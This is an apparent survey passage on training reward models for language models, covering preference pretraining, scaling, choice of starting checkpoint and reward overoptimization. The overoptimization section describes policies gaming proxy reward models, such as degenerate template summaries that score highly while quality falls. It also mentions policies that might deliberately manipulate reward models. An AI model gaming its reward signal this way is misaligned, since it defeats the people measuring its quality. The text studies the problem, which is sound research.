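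Binary pretraining worked better than ranked pretraining. Suppose answer A was more popular than answer B. In ranked pretraining, the model learns to score A above B. In binary pretraining, it learns to score A labeled "good" above A labeled "bad", and B labeled "bad" above B labeled "good". After the final training stage, accuracy was about 5 points higher with binary pretraining when that stage used 500 comparisons, and 2 points higher when it used 5,000.

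The probable explanation is that ranked pretraining places every text on one scale, which may be the wrong scale for the next task. Voters on a physics forum might favour a page of equations about the sky, while a chatbot user wants one sentence. Training on the user's choices then has to undo part of the earlier ranking. A binary pair contains the same text twice with different labels, so the model learns only whether a label fits and never has to rank one text against another. Askell and colleagues' experiment with synthetic data supported this explanation.

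### Where scaling works and where it stalls

Preference pretraining has since grown much larger. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on 15 million pairs of Stack Exchange answers, using readers' votes as labels. They had first compared forums, using 800,000 pairs from each, and found that training on Stack Exchange transferred best to standard tests. Votes from its mathematics board alone were nearly as useful. A model trained only on those votes predicted chatbot users' choices 62.9% of the time, compared with 62.8% for a model trained on the whole site.

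The effect of further training depended on the kind of test:

- Adversarial tests contain responses with a planted flaw, such as a factual error or a well-written answer to the wrong question. Models of every size improved steadily with more data.
- Objective tests have checkable answers, in areas such as mathematics, code and science. The 72-billion-parameter model improved on all six. The 7-billion-parameter one improved slightly on two and got worse on some of the harder ones, and the smallest didn't improve on any.
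- Subjective tests record which response people or GPT-4 preferred. More data brought no lasting improvement at any size, and the two larger models did about equally well.

Wang and colleagues attribute part of the subjective result to style. Early in training, their reward models were right on 82% of the forum pairs in which voters had preferred the longer answer, but only 57% of those in which voters had preferred the shorter one. With more training, accuracy stayed level on the first group and kept rising on the second. Larger models and more data weakened the link between length and score. But many chatbot users and GPT-4 favor long, heavily formatted answers, so a reward model whose scores depend less on style can become less accurate at predicting their choices. After a statistical correction for length and formatting, the 72-billion-parameter model predicted chatbot users' choices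 better than the 7-billion-parameter one, but was still slightly worse at predicting GPT-4's.

Style can't explain everything, since correcting for it hardly changed results on HelpSteer2, whose annotators followed detailed guidelines, and more pretraining didn't help there either. Forum voters may value different things from the people who label chat responses.

The contrast persisted after further training on about 800,000 ordinary comparisons. These reward models skipped the forum pretraining, and the accuracies include the correction for style:

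| Test | Source of the label | 7B | 72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPE, human preference | Chatbot users' choices | 66.2% | 68.1% |
| RMB, helpfulness | GPT-4, with human checks | 78.7% | 79.3% |
| OffsetBias | Planted flaws | 83.4% | 87.9% |
| PPE, code | Checkable answers | 75.1% | 82.3% |
| PPE, college-level knowledge | Checkable answers | 68.0% | 79.0% |
| PPE, mathematics | Checkable answers | 79.0% | 79.4% |

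A tenfold increase in parameters raised accuracy by 11 points on knowledge but only 2 on users' choices. Part of this difference arises because accuracy can approach 100% on questions whose correct answer doesn't depend on who labels it, while personal choices are noisy, which makes the maximum much lower. The mathematics row shows that objective tests shouldn't all be treated alike, although the same two models scored 76.6% and 87.8% on a different mathematics test.

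Forum pretraining helped most when comparisons were scarce. With 7,000 comparisons from HelpSteer2, the 72-billion-parameter model scored 69.9% on PPE mathematics, slightly below the smaller model's 71.0%. With forum pretraining first, the larger model reached 77.2% and the smaller one 71.6%. The larger model apparently had relevant ability that training on 7,000 comparisons alone didn't bring out. With 800,000 comparisons, the same pretraining raised none of the larger model's reward-model test scores by as much as 4 points and slightly lowered several.

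Reward models can also be pretrained without preference data. In *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained reward models called POLAR to recognise whether two responses came from the same language model. For each prompt, they took two responses from one model and one from another, and used the Bradley–Terry loss to train the reward model to score the matching pair above the mismatched one. This requires no labellers, so the supply of data is almost unlimited. Afterwards, people ranked three responses to each prompt. The best became a reference, and the reward model learned to score the second-best above the worst when comparing each with the reference.

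Dou and colleagues found that their reward model, POLAR, improves with computing power according to a power law. The 7-billion-parameter version beat the 72-billion-parameter WorldPM by an average of 5.8 points on preference tests. But POLAR needs a reference response to score anything, and ordinary reward models don't get one. Krumdick and colleagues had already shown how much a good reference can help a judge that doesn't know the answer, so the result doesn't show that this kind of pretraining alone makes up for a tenfold difference in size.

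### Can better data replace size?

In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) kept the usual Bradley–Terry loss and concentrated on the comparison data. They gathered 40 million public pairs and kept 26 million. People first checked a small set, using search engines for facts and running code where necessary. Language models then labelled similar pairs, using the human-checked ones as examples, and the researchers repeatedly searched for more pairs like those their current reward model got wrong. For the remaining millions, they relied on agreement between reward models and language-model judges.

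They trained seven reward models on this same data. The first column of results is an average over seven benchmarks. RM-Bench's hard setting tests whether a reward model can choose the better response when style favours the worse one.

| Starting model | Average | PPE, human preference | RewardBench 2 | RM-Bench, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 70.9 | 65.3 | 61.3 | 54.8 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 75.2 | 67.6 | 68.3 | 59.7 |
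| Qwen3 4B | 77.8 | 69.5 | 75.5 | 67.9 |
| Qwen3 8B | 79.3 | 70.6 | 78.2 | 70.1 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 72.3 | 66.6 | 64.3 | 57.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 77.1 | 69.1 | 74.7 | 67.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 85.8 | 77.3 | 84.1 | 86.5 |

The best earlier open reward model had 70 billion parameters and averaged 73.8. The 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model beat it on average and on five of the seven benchmarks, losing on RewardBench and RewardBench 2. The new Skywork model built on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 averaged almost 17 points more than an older Skywork model built on the same base, which had averaged 69.1. On chatbot users' choices, the score rose from 62.2 to 77.3, so better training comparisons helped a great deal on the kind of test where size helps least. Some of that gain may come from training pairs that resemble the benchmarks, since the pool drew on more than 40 public sources.

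In an early version of the project, training on 12 million additional uncurated pairs did no better than training on the small initial set. But about 290,000 curated pairs were enough for an 8-billion-parameter model to outperform the earlier 70-billion-parameter one. Liu and colleagues also tested which parts of the human checking helped. When annotators saw only the conversation and two responses, their labels raised the average by 0.4 points. Adding notes on what a good response should contain raised it by 1.1, and the full procedure with outside tools raised it by 3.2.

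*WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) used a cheaper source of training data, the messages chatbot users write after receiving a response. A language model classified each message, for example as a complaint about an error or a sign of satisfaction. About 82% of the messages gave no explicit verdict and only 1% were explicitly positive, but filtering produced 186,000 usable examples. The reward model learned to predict four ordered levels of satisfaction without paired responses. With the same amount of data, examples from ten times as many users gave consistently better results.

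The 8-billion-parameter version of WildReward beat the 4-billion-parameter one on every test. Peng and colleagues report that their models surpass 70-billion-parameter ones, but the 8-billion-parameter model beat the best of those only on RM-Bench's hard setting and PPE's correctness test. A comparison with Skywork is more informative, since both teams started from Qwen3 8B. Skywork's version scored 70.6 on PPE human preference and 75.1 on PPE correctness, compared with 62.5 and 65.6 for WildReward. Even Skywork's smallest Qwen model, with 0.6 billion parameters, did better on both, at 65.3 and 68.3. The two projects used different training objectives and data, but the data is more likely to be the cause of such a large gap.

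A small number of labels can also affect accuracy far more than doubling the model's size. Users often complain when a chatbot rightly refuses a dangerous request, and Peng and colleagues corrected about 572 examples where this had happened. Their 4-billion-parameter model favoured the proper refusal 28.5% of the time on one safety test without the corrections and 90.4% with them. But the corrections also lowered its accuracy on harmless requests, where it should favour a helpful answer, from 97.0% to 72.0%.

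A small reward model trained on good data can thus match a much larger one trained on poor data. When both are trained on the same comparisons, though, the larger model has still been more accurate. Within the Qwen3 family, accuracy rose with each increase in size, although the last doubling added only 1.5 points to the average. Most of the gain was on harder material. From the smallest Qwen model to the largest, the score rose by less than 2 points on RM-Bench's easy setting and by 15 on its hard setting.

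### Why parameter count is a poor measure across families

The Skywork results also show that parameter count can be misleading. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B are about the same size and were trained on the same comparisons, but the Llama reward model's average was 6.5 points higher. That gap is larger than the one between the Qwen models with 1.7 and 8 billion parameters. At smaller sizes, however, the 3-billion-parameter Llama did slightly worse than the 4-billion-parameter Qwen. Going from 3 to 8 billion parameters raised Llama's average by 8.7 points, while going from 4 to 8 billion raised Qwen's by 1.5.

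Parameter count is a reasonable stand-in for capability when all else is equal. Askell and colleagues trained all their language models on 400 billion tokens of the same mixture, and Bai and colleagues used models with the same specifications. The larger models were more capable because they had learned more from the same text. Model families differ in their pretraining text, amount of training and later fine-tuning, any of which can change what a model knows and how easily it learns to use that knowledge from a few comparisons. A newer family isn't necessarily a better starting point either. Qwen3, for example, came out after Llama 3.1.

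Leaderboards rarely help separate these causes. Liu and colleagues found that 16 of the top 20 reward models on RewardBench shared a starting model, directly or indirectly, or had trained on very similar data. As RewardBench scores rose from about 80 to above 90, scores on newer tests didn't reliably rise. To measure the effect of the starting model, researchers have to keep the comparisons fixed and change only the checkpoint, as Ahrabian and colleagues did with 40 checkpoints.

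## Should a reward model start from a pretrained, supervised or fully trained chat model?

An early comparison of starting checkpoints found little difference between them. Ouyang and colleagues described InstructGPT's reward model as a retrained copy of the supervised model, but the one they used started as a 6-billion-parameter GPT-3 that they had fine-tuned on nine public datasets, mostly reading comprehension and multiple-choice questions. They chose this starting point "mostly for historical reasons", and got similar results when they started from GPT-3 itself or from the supervised model.

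The InstructGPT paper gives no numbers for this comparison, so "similar" could mean a gap of a point or two. The possible starting models also differed less than they do now. InstructGPT's supervised model had trained on fewer than 13,000 demonstrations, whereas developers now put a chat model through several longer stages of training.

Ouyang and colleagues were more concerned about the reward model's size. They thought a model with 175 billion parameters could predict held-out comparisons better, but they used 6 billion for stability and to save compute. Stability mattered especially because PPO's value function would start from the same weights. In preliminary experiments, reward models with 6 billion parameters trained reliably at a wide range of learning rates and produced equally good policies.

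### Forty chat models, one dataset

Ahrabian and colleagues ran a much broader comparison of 40 public chat models with 0.5 to 10.3 billion parameters, the largest size their hardware could train. They turned each into two reward models using Nvidia's HelpSteer2 data, one trained by regression on the five ratings and the other with the Bradley–Terry loss on the comparisons. They searched over ten learning rates for each model, and the project took about 4,500 GPU-hours.

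They tested the resulting reward models on RewardBench, which contains pairs of responses from 23 datasets, sorted into four categories. Chat contains fairly easy pairs, and Chat Hard contains pairs in which the worse response is harder to spot. Safety tests whether a reward model prefers a refusal when one is appropriate. Reasoning covers code (69% of its pairs) and mathematics (31%). The overall score is the average of the four accuracies.

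To check the labels, Ahrabian and colleagues had doctoral students judge 50 of the pairs that the ten best reward models most often got wrong. The majority vote of three students matched the benchmark's label 98% of the time, so nearly all of these were real mistakes by the reward models.

In December 2024, about half of the top 30 entries on the RewardBench leaderboard started from a Llama 3 model. This table compares the best Llama in each size class with the best alternative:

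| Size class | Training | Best Llama | Best alternative | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 3B | Ratings | 67.8 (1B) | 78.6 (Qwen2.5 1.5B) | 10.8 |
| Under 3B | Comparisons | 55.6 (1B) | 69.9 (Gemma 2 2B) | 14.3 |
| 3B to 6B | Ratings | 77.7 (3B) | 80.8 (Qwen2.5 3B) | 3.1 |
| 3B to 6B | Comparisons | 56.9 (3B) | 70.5 (Qwen2.5 3B) | 13.6 |
| 6B and over | Ratings | 84.3 (8B) | 88.1 (Gemma 2 9B) | 3.8 |
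| 6B and over | Comparisons | 68.7 (8B) | 76.1 (Qwen2.5 7B) | 7.4 |

Ahrabian and colleagues report gains of 3% to 14%, which match the percentage points in the last column. The largest gain overstates the effect of the model family, because the Gemma model in that comparison has twice as many parameters as the Llama model. But the two 3-billion-parameter models, which are almost exactly the same size, still differ by 13.6 points when trained on comparisons.

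Models trained on comparisons scored surprisingly low, given that guessing would score 50. Falcon3 10B reached 85.9 with ratings but only 57.7 with comparisons, although the responses were the same. With about 6,800 pairs in batches of 64, one epoch is only about 106 updates, and Ahrabian and colleagues saw more overfitting and instability with the Bradley–Terry loss. The scores may depend as much on how easily a model adapts in such a short training run as on its existing knowledge. The gap between ratings and comparisons was smaller for some of the strongest models, which fits Nvidia's finding that the two methods worked about equally well at 70 billion parameters.

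### From pretrained model to chat model

All 40 models already had some chat training. Ahrabian and colleagues used Tulu 3, an open chat model that the Allen Institute for AI built from Meta's pretrained Llama 3.1 8B, to find out what each stage contributes. The institute released checkpoints after supervised fine-tuning, after DPO and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The table also includes Hermes 3 and Meta's own Llama Instruct, two other chat models built from the same pretrained model. All the scores come from training on ratings.

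| Starting model | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, pretrained | 93.9 | 53.7 | 64.7 | 79.1 | 72.9 |
| Tulu 3, supervised | 95.3 | 70.8 | 84.9 | 85.8 | 84.2 |
| Tulu 3, after DPO | 94.7 | 69.1 | 82.3 | 80.1 | 81.6 |
| Tulu 3, after reinforcement learning | 93.3 | 65.6 | 83.5 | 78.5 | 80.2 |
| Llama Instruct | 95.3 | 68.2 | 84.6 | 84.7 | 83.2 |
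| Hermes 3 | 95.5 | 71.3 | 83.8 | 74.0 | 81.1 |

Supervised fine-tuning added 11.3 points, and more than four-fifths of that came from Chat Hard and Safety. On ordinary chat, the pretrained model was already about as good as the others. None of HelpSteer2's five ratings covers safety, so the reward models' ability to judge refusals probably came mostly from their starting models.

The next two stages of training lowered the score by 4 points. Ahrabian and colleagues suggest that a focus on human alignment slightly degrades other abilities. They were surprised that Reasoning fell the most, since the last stage was meant to improve mathematics. However, most of the Reasoning category is code.

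This decline may not be real, because reasoning scores in the experiment vary in ways that capability can't easily explain. A reward model built on Llama 3.2 3B scored 59.3 in this category, while one built on the 1-billion-parameter version scored 70.2. Similarly, a Phi-3 model with 3.8 billion parameters scored 83.6, while one with 7.4 billion scored 57.0. The 7-point fall between stages of Tulu could easily come from the same instability. The supervised checkpoint also did best when trained on comparisons, scoring 62.1 overall against 58.6 and 58.8 for the other two stages, but all three scores are too close to guessing to add much evidence.

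### A harder test and fifty times as many comparisons

The Allen Institute ran its own comparison of checkpoints for *RewardBench 2*, which introduced a benchmark of the same name. About 70% of the benchmark's 1,865 prompts are previously unreleased questions that people had typed into a chatbot. Most prompts come with one good response and three bad ones, so guessing scores 25% instead of 50%. The benchmark has six domains, and the overall score weights them equally:

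- Factuality (475 prompts) tests whether a reward model notices errors, including subtle ones planted deep in a response.
- Precise instruction following (160) uses requests such as answering without the letter u.
- Math (183) ranges from school geometry to university calculus.
- Safety (450) tests whether a reward model prefers the right choice between refusing and complying.
- Focus (495) pairs a relevant answer with three that respond to a slightly different question.
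- Ties (102) asks questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. Every right answer should score above every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong should be larger than any gap among the right answers.

Leading reward models scored about 20 points lower on this benchmark than on the original. The researchers also trained 120 reward models with the Bradley–Terry loss. To compare checkpoints, they used about 350,000 preference pairs, with 270,000 labelled by GPT-4o and 80,000 taken from Skywork's earlier collection.

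| Starting model | Factuality | Instructions | Math | Safety | Focus | Ties | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, pretrained | 72.0 | 36.2 | 61.2 | 82.7 | 83.2 | 54.1 | 64.9 |
| Tulu 3, supervised | 73.3 | 38.8 | 57.9 | 89.8 | 88.9 | 60.6 | 68.2 |
| Tulu 3, after DPO | 75.2 | 38.8 | 62.8 | 86.0 | 85.5 | 64.0 | 68.7 |
| Tulu 3, after reinforcement learning | 76.4 | 40.0 | 61.7 | 86.4 | 84.8 | 62.8 | 68.7 |
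| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 74.3 | 44.4 | 61.7 | 89.6 | 90.7 | 76.4 | 72.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, pretrained | 69.9 | 36.2 | 68.3 | 83.1 | 80.8 | 71.1 | 68.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 74.7 | 44.4 | 71.6 | 79.8 | 81.4 | 87.6 | 73.3 |

Every post-trained Llama beat the pretrained one, and Llama Instruct beat all three Tulu checkpoints by at least 4 points. Qwen Instruct also beat pretrained Qwen. Much of the improvement comes from the Ties category, which has the fewest prompts but counts for a sixth of the score. Without it, Instruct's lead over the pretrained model falls from 7.9 points to 5.1 for Llama and from 5.1 to 2.7 for Qwen, and Qwen Instruct falls behind Llama Instruct.

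The reward models tended to keep the strengths of their starting checkpoints. Qwen Instruct is good at mathematics, and the reward model built on it scored higher on Math than two built on 70-billion-parameter models. Good post-training could make up for a large difference in size. The reward model built on the 8-billion-parameter Llama Instruct scored 72.8 overall, while one built on a supervised 70-billion-parameter Tulu scored 72.2. The one built on the 70-billion-parameter Llama Instruct scored 76.1.

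### Why the results disagree

Noise could explain the disagreement about whether DPO and reinforcement learning make a checkpoint worse. The three Tulu checkpoints are within half a point of one another on the newer benchmark, while sampling error on an overall score is about 1.3 points because some domains have so few prompts. *RewardBench 2* also reports two pairs of reward models trained with the same listed settings, and the scores within each pair differ by about a point.

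The table also reports only the best run for each checkpoint, which favours checkpoints with more runs. The researchers did most of their tuning on the supervised Tulu, so its score may be slightly inflated. On the GPT-4o comparisons alone, that checkpoint's score varied from 49.8 to 63.5 depending on the learning rate and number of epochs, a larger difference than the gap between the best and worst checkpoints in the table.

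A larger set of comparisons might also reduce the influence of the starting checkpoint. With Skywork's 80,000 comparisons, the supervised Tulu beat the final Tulu by 1.5 points. With the 270,000 from GPT-4o, the supervised model led by 1.0, and with both sets it trailed by 0.5. The gap shrank as the data grew, as expected, but the differences are about the size of the noise.

Ouyang and colleagues had at least 200,000 comparisons, which may be part of the reason their starting point made little difference. The amount of data can't be the whole explanation, because with 350,000 comparisons, pretrained Llama still scored 8 points lower than Llama Instruct. Differences between model families can persist with far more data. Liu and colleagues' Llama 3.1 8B reward model still outscored their Qwen3 8B one after 26 million pairs. Nearly half of its lead on the newer benchmark came from precise instruction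 following, where the Llama model scored 66.2 and the Qwen model 49.1.

The gap in values that Christian and colleagues found between Llama and Gemma was still striking in public reward models that other researchers had trained on more than 630,000 comparisons. The training method deliberately preserved the starting model's ability to write text, and may have preserved its preferences too. The pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of each family had the same leanings, so starting from the pretrained version probably wouldn't avoid them.

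The range of tasks seems to explain more of the disagreement with InstructGPT. Ouyang and colleagues trained and tested mainly on customers' requests, nearly half of which asked for a piece of writing. Chat is the closest RewardBench category, and there the pretrained Llama trailed the supervised Tulu by only 1.4 points. The large gaps were in categories that HelpSteer2's ratings didn't directly cover. The Allen Institute's training data did help with safety, and on its Safety test the gap between the same two checkpoints was 7 points instead of 20. Pretrained Qwen even did better on Safety than Qwen Instruct. (The two Safety tests are different, so the sizes of the gaps aren't strictly comparable.)

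Contamination may also explain some of the chat models' advantage, though it is unlikely to explain all of it. RewardBench took its prompts from existing tests, which could have been in the chat models' training data, but chat models also did better on the newer benchmark, where most prompts were unseen.

A slight bias toward responses from a reward model's own model family is harder to rule out. In another experiment for *RewardBench 2*, reward models ranked responses from eight language models to 977 prompts. Reward models built on Llama, Qwen and Tulu each ranked their own family's responses slightly higher than the other reward models did, even when the researchers separated the results by training data. The benchmark uses responses from 20 models, which should limit the effect.

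Chat formatting could also put a pretrained model at a disadvantage, because it has to learn the markers that separate the user's turn from the assistant's. InstructGPT's prompts were plain text, so GPT-3 didn't have this problem. The effect is probably small, since unfamiliar markers should also make ordinary chat harder to judge, and the pretrained Llama scored 93.9 there. None of these experiments tested the effect directly by training the same checkpoint with and without the markers.

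### Choosing a checkpoint without training them all

Training 40 reward models is too expensive for most developers, so Ahrabian and colleagues looked for a cheaper way to choose a starting model. They compared the reward models' scores with the starting models' results on more than 30 standard benchmarks. Several correlations were 0.8 or higher. The best single predictor was ANLI, a deliberately difficult test of whether one statement follows from another.

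A high correlation across 40 models may mostly reflect the difference between weak and strong models, but a developer needs to find the best few. Ahrabian and colleagues therefore counted how many of the top reward models each benchmark would have picked out, and kept the benchmarks that identified at least two of the best five and seven of the best ten. Random picks would include about 0.6 of the best five and 2.5 of the best ten, so these benchmarks are useful for making a shortlist. But even ANLI, the best of them, was unreliable for choosing the top few.

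A formula combining five measures did better. It improved the overlap with the actual top five to ten by an average of 18% over the single benchmark with the highest correlation. The measures were two coding tests, a test of recognising toxic text, the instruction-following test IFEval and the number of parameters. This mix makes sense because RewardBench covers code, safety and chat. However, the researchers fitted the formula to all 40 models and ranked the same 40 with it, so it would probably do worse on new ones.

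They also tried to estimate what data each model was pretrained on. They took a million documents from code repositories, books, scientific papers, Wikipedia and Stack Exchange, and measured the probability each model assigned to them, assuming that models assign higher probability to text like their pretraining data. Adding the averages for the five sources to the formula cut its typical error from 3.2% to 1.7%. Pretraining data may therefore affect a reward model in ways that ordinary benchmark scores don't measure, although a formula with ten predictors could easily overfit data from 40 models.

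No such formula can account for the comparisons a developer plans to use, and these can change how the models rank. Qwen2.5 7B Instruct beat Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with both training methods used by Ahrabian and colleagues. In the Allen Institute's experiments, Qwen scored about 6 points lower than Llama when trained on either set of comparisons alone, but half a point higher when trained on both. Developers are probably better off training a few shortlisted chat models on their own comparisons, including one from the policy's own family if they plan to use PPO.

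## How far can a policy be trained against a reward model before quality falls?

A reward model can predict people's choices well on held-out comparisons and still fail once a policy has been trained against it heavily enough. Stiennon and colleagues trained several summarising policies against an early 1.3-billion-parameter reward model, varying the KL penalty so that some moved much further from the supervised model than others. Labellers compared the policies' summaries with Reddit users' own. Light training improved the summaries. With heavier training, labellers liked them less than the reward model predicted, and eventually its scores became anti-correlated with human preference.

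The most heavily trained policy reached a KL divergence of about 250 nats, compared with 14 to 18 for the policies in the main results. It wrote nearly every summary to the same strange template. One Reddit user wrote that he was 28, lived in San Jose and wanted to learn gymnastics. The policy's summary began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby" and ended with an obscene plea for a change of policy. Its summaries of posts about a broken fridge and a flatmate's rent had almost the same wording. The summaries still conveyed the rough gist of the posts, and the reward model scored them highly.

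This is overoptimization, in which the reward model's score keeps rising while true quality falls.

### Why training finds the reward model's mistakes

A response can score highly because it is good or because the reward model overrates it, and picking the highest scores selects for both. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work out a simple case. Suppose the score is true quality plus an independent error, and both follow normal distributions. If the score rises by x, the expected rise in true quality is

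x · Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error)).

When the reward model's error has half the variance of quality, two-thirds of any gain in score is a gain in quality. Quality therefore rises less than the score, but it still rises whenever the score does.

Quality falls only if the errors behave differently, for example by growing as the policy moves away from the reward model's training data. Suppose the longer answer was always better in the comparisons. The reward model learns to reward length, and the policy then writes answers longer than any the labellers saw, even though the extra length no longer helps. Gao and colleagues had seen policies do this in other experiments. They treat both cases as forms of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

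### An experiment with a known answer

Measuring the rise and fall precisely would take a huge number of human labels, so Gao and colleagues replaced the labellers with a model. They used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the "gold" model and treated its scores as the truth. In each of 100,000 pairs of responses, the one with the higher gold score was labelled as preferred. They then trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these labels. Finally, they optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using either best-of-n sampling or PPO without a KL penalty, and scored the results with the gold model.

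For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", a proxy with 12 million parameters picked these answers:

| Samples (n) | Highest-scoring answer, in brief | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The proxy reward model scored a correct answer highest among ten samples, but among a hundred it scored a wrong answer even higher. Results for single questions are erratic like this, but averages over many questions follow smooth curves.

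To plot those curves, Gao and colleagues needed a measure of how hard each method had optimized, and they used the KL divergence from the initial policy. For best-of-n, a formula gives it directly. Let u be the share of the policy's responses that score lower than a given response. For a random response, u is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. For the best of n, its density is n uⁿ⁻¹, so the divergence is

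KL = ∫₀¹ n uⁿ⁻¹ log(n uⁿ⁻¹) du = log n − (n − 1)/n.

This is 1.8 nats for n = 16, 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 10.0 for n = 60,000, so each further nat requires nearly three times as many samples. The calculation assumes that no two responses tie. Real models can produce the same response twice, and *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) gives the formula as an upper bound.

### Where quality peaks

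Let d be the square root of the KL divergence, and set the initial policy's average gold score to zero. Gao and colleagues found that the gold score R follows

R = d(a − b d) for best-of-n, and

R = d(a − b log d) for reinforcement learning.

The coefficient a describes the initial improvement and b the strength of overoptimization. Each method has its own values of a and b. The second formula can't hold very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

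Setting the derivative to zero gives the peaks. For best-of-n, a − 2bd = 0, so the peak is at d = a/(2b), where the gold score is a²/(4b). For reinforcement learning, a − b log d − b = 0, so the peak is at d = exp(a/b − 1), where the gold score is b times d. Here is an example with made-up coefficients, a = 0.6 for both methods, b = 0.1 for best-of-n and b = 0.2 for reinforcement learning:

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
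|---|---|---|
| d at the peak | 3 | 7.4 |
| KL at the peak | 9 nats | 55 nats |
| Gold score at the peak | 0.90 | 1.48 |
| KL at which the gold score is back to zero | 36 nats | 403 nats |

Best-of-n needs about 22,000 samples per prompt to reach the peak at 9 nats, so few developers would get that far. A long reinforcement learning run could easily pass 55 nats.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. But no simple formula fit the proxy's own scores well.

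Reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-n for the same improvement, partly because a policy can change in ways unrelated to the reward, so its larger KL at the peak doesn't make it safer. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold scores against proxy scores instead of KL, the two methods looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak. Stiennon and colleagues had similarly found that human judges considered best-of-n and PPO summaries about equally good at the same average reward, but the PPO policy was further from the supervised model. A KL limit that works for one method is therefore a poor guide for the other.

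### What changes with capability

Larger proxies allowed more optimization before quality fell. As the proxy's parameter count grew, b fell smoothly and roughly logarithmically, while a stayed about constant for reinforcement learning. Small changes in b move the peak a lot because b appears inside an exponential. In the example above, lowering b from 0.20 to 0.18 raises the peak gold score from 1.48 to 1.86 and nearly doubles the KL at which it occurs, from 55 to 106 nats.

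With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxy reward models of every size did little better than chance. Guessing gives a loss of 0.693, and after 2,000 comparisons the average loss was still 0.686. Training on the same 2,000 four times barely changed it, while training on 8,000 different comparisons lowered it to 0.655. Above the threshold, larger proxies generally improved faster, but they didn't reach the threshold noticeably earlier. That last result contradicted other findings inside OpenAI, so it may be specific to this set-up.

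Gao and colleagues trained policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters against the same proxies. The larger policy started with better answers and gained less from training. The two policies' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores, even though a larger policy might be expected to find the proxy's weaknesses sooner.

Two policy sizes are too few to establish a trend. The gold model was no bigger than the larger policy, so it may also have missed some of that policy's mistakes, since stronger models' errors are harder to catch. Gao and colleagues also warn that their curves may not hold for policies that can deliberately manipulate the reward model, which theirs could not do.

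Gao and colleagues tested the KL penalty separately. In their experiment it worked like early stopping, ending training sooner on the same curve without improving the gold score at any given KL. It raised the proxy score at a given KL, which widened the gap between the two scores. They suspected that the result was sensitive to their training settings.

### How the limit grows with data

Gao and colleagues varied the number of comparisons but found no clean formula for its effect on a and b. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supply one. They treat the possible responses as independent draws from a normal distribution of quality with standard deviation σ. The best of m draws is about σ√(2 log m) better than average. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, so they can't support a larger gain than choosing the best of those. A KL budget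 of K nats imposes its own limit of σ√(2K). Together these give

gain ≤ σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the share of responses that are relevant to any one prompt, a rough measure of how well comparisons carry over to new prompts.

The limit from K explains why quality at first rises in proportion to d, the square root of the KL divergence. The limit from M rises slowly with extra data. In the most favorable case, p = 1, a thousand comparisons allow a gain of at most 3.9σ, and a million allow 5.4σ. The largest useful KL divergence rises from 7.6 to 14.5 nats. Training beyond it can't improve quality further on average and risks exploiting the proxy's errors.

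Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies built on Qwen3 base models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They used 600 to 300,000 comparisons and recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n reached with up to 8,192 samples. For the smallest proxy, a straight line in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for a line in √M and 57.1% for a line in M.

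A developer can't find a safe KL budget once and keep it, because the budget should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. The fit is also close from 600 comparisons upwards, which makes a sharp threshold at 2,000 unlikely. That threshold may have come from Gao and colleagues' older models or their training settings.

The exact shape of the curve is less certain. A line in log M, without the square root, explained 99.0% of the variation for the smallest proxy and fit slightly better than the square-root form when the labels were noisy. The data clearly favoured the square-root form only for the two larger proxies with noise-free labels. Every dataset had 300 comparisons per prompt, so the smallest covered two prompts and the largest a thousand. Spreading the same number of comparisons over more prompts might give a different curve. Aouad and colleagues also selected or reweighted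 samples from a fixed model instead of training a policy, and such samples can't drift as far from the original model as a policy can in reinforcement learning.

### Overoptimization under DPO

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but its policies still overoptimize. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on the Reddit summary comparisons. They used DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, with seven strengths of the KL constraint for each method. GPT-4 then compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

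Quality rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. With weak constraints, quality often peaked only a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data. IPO, which aims for a fixed score gap, was less prone to this decline than the other two methods. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates well, but their best-of-n formula fitted them about equally well, so these results don't show which shape is right.

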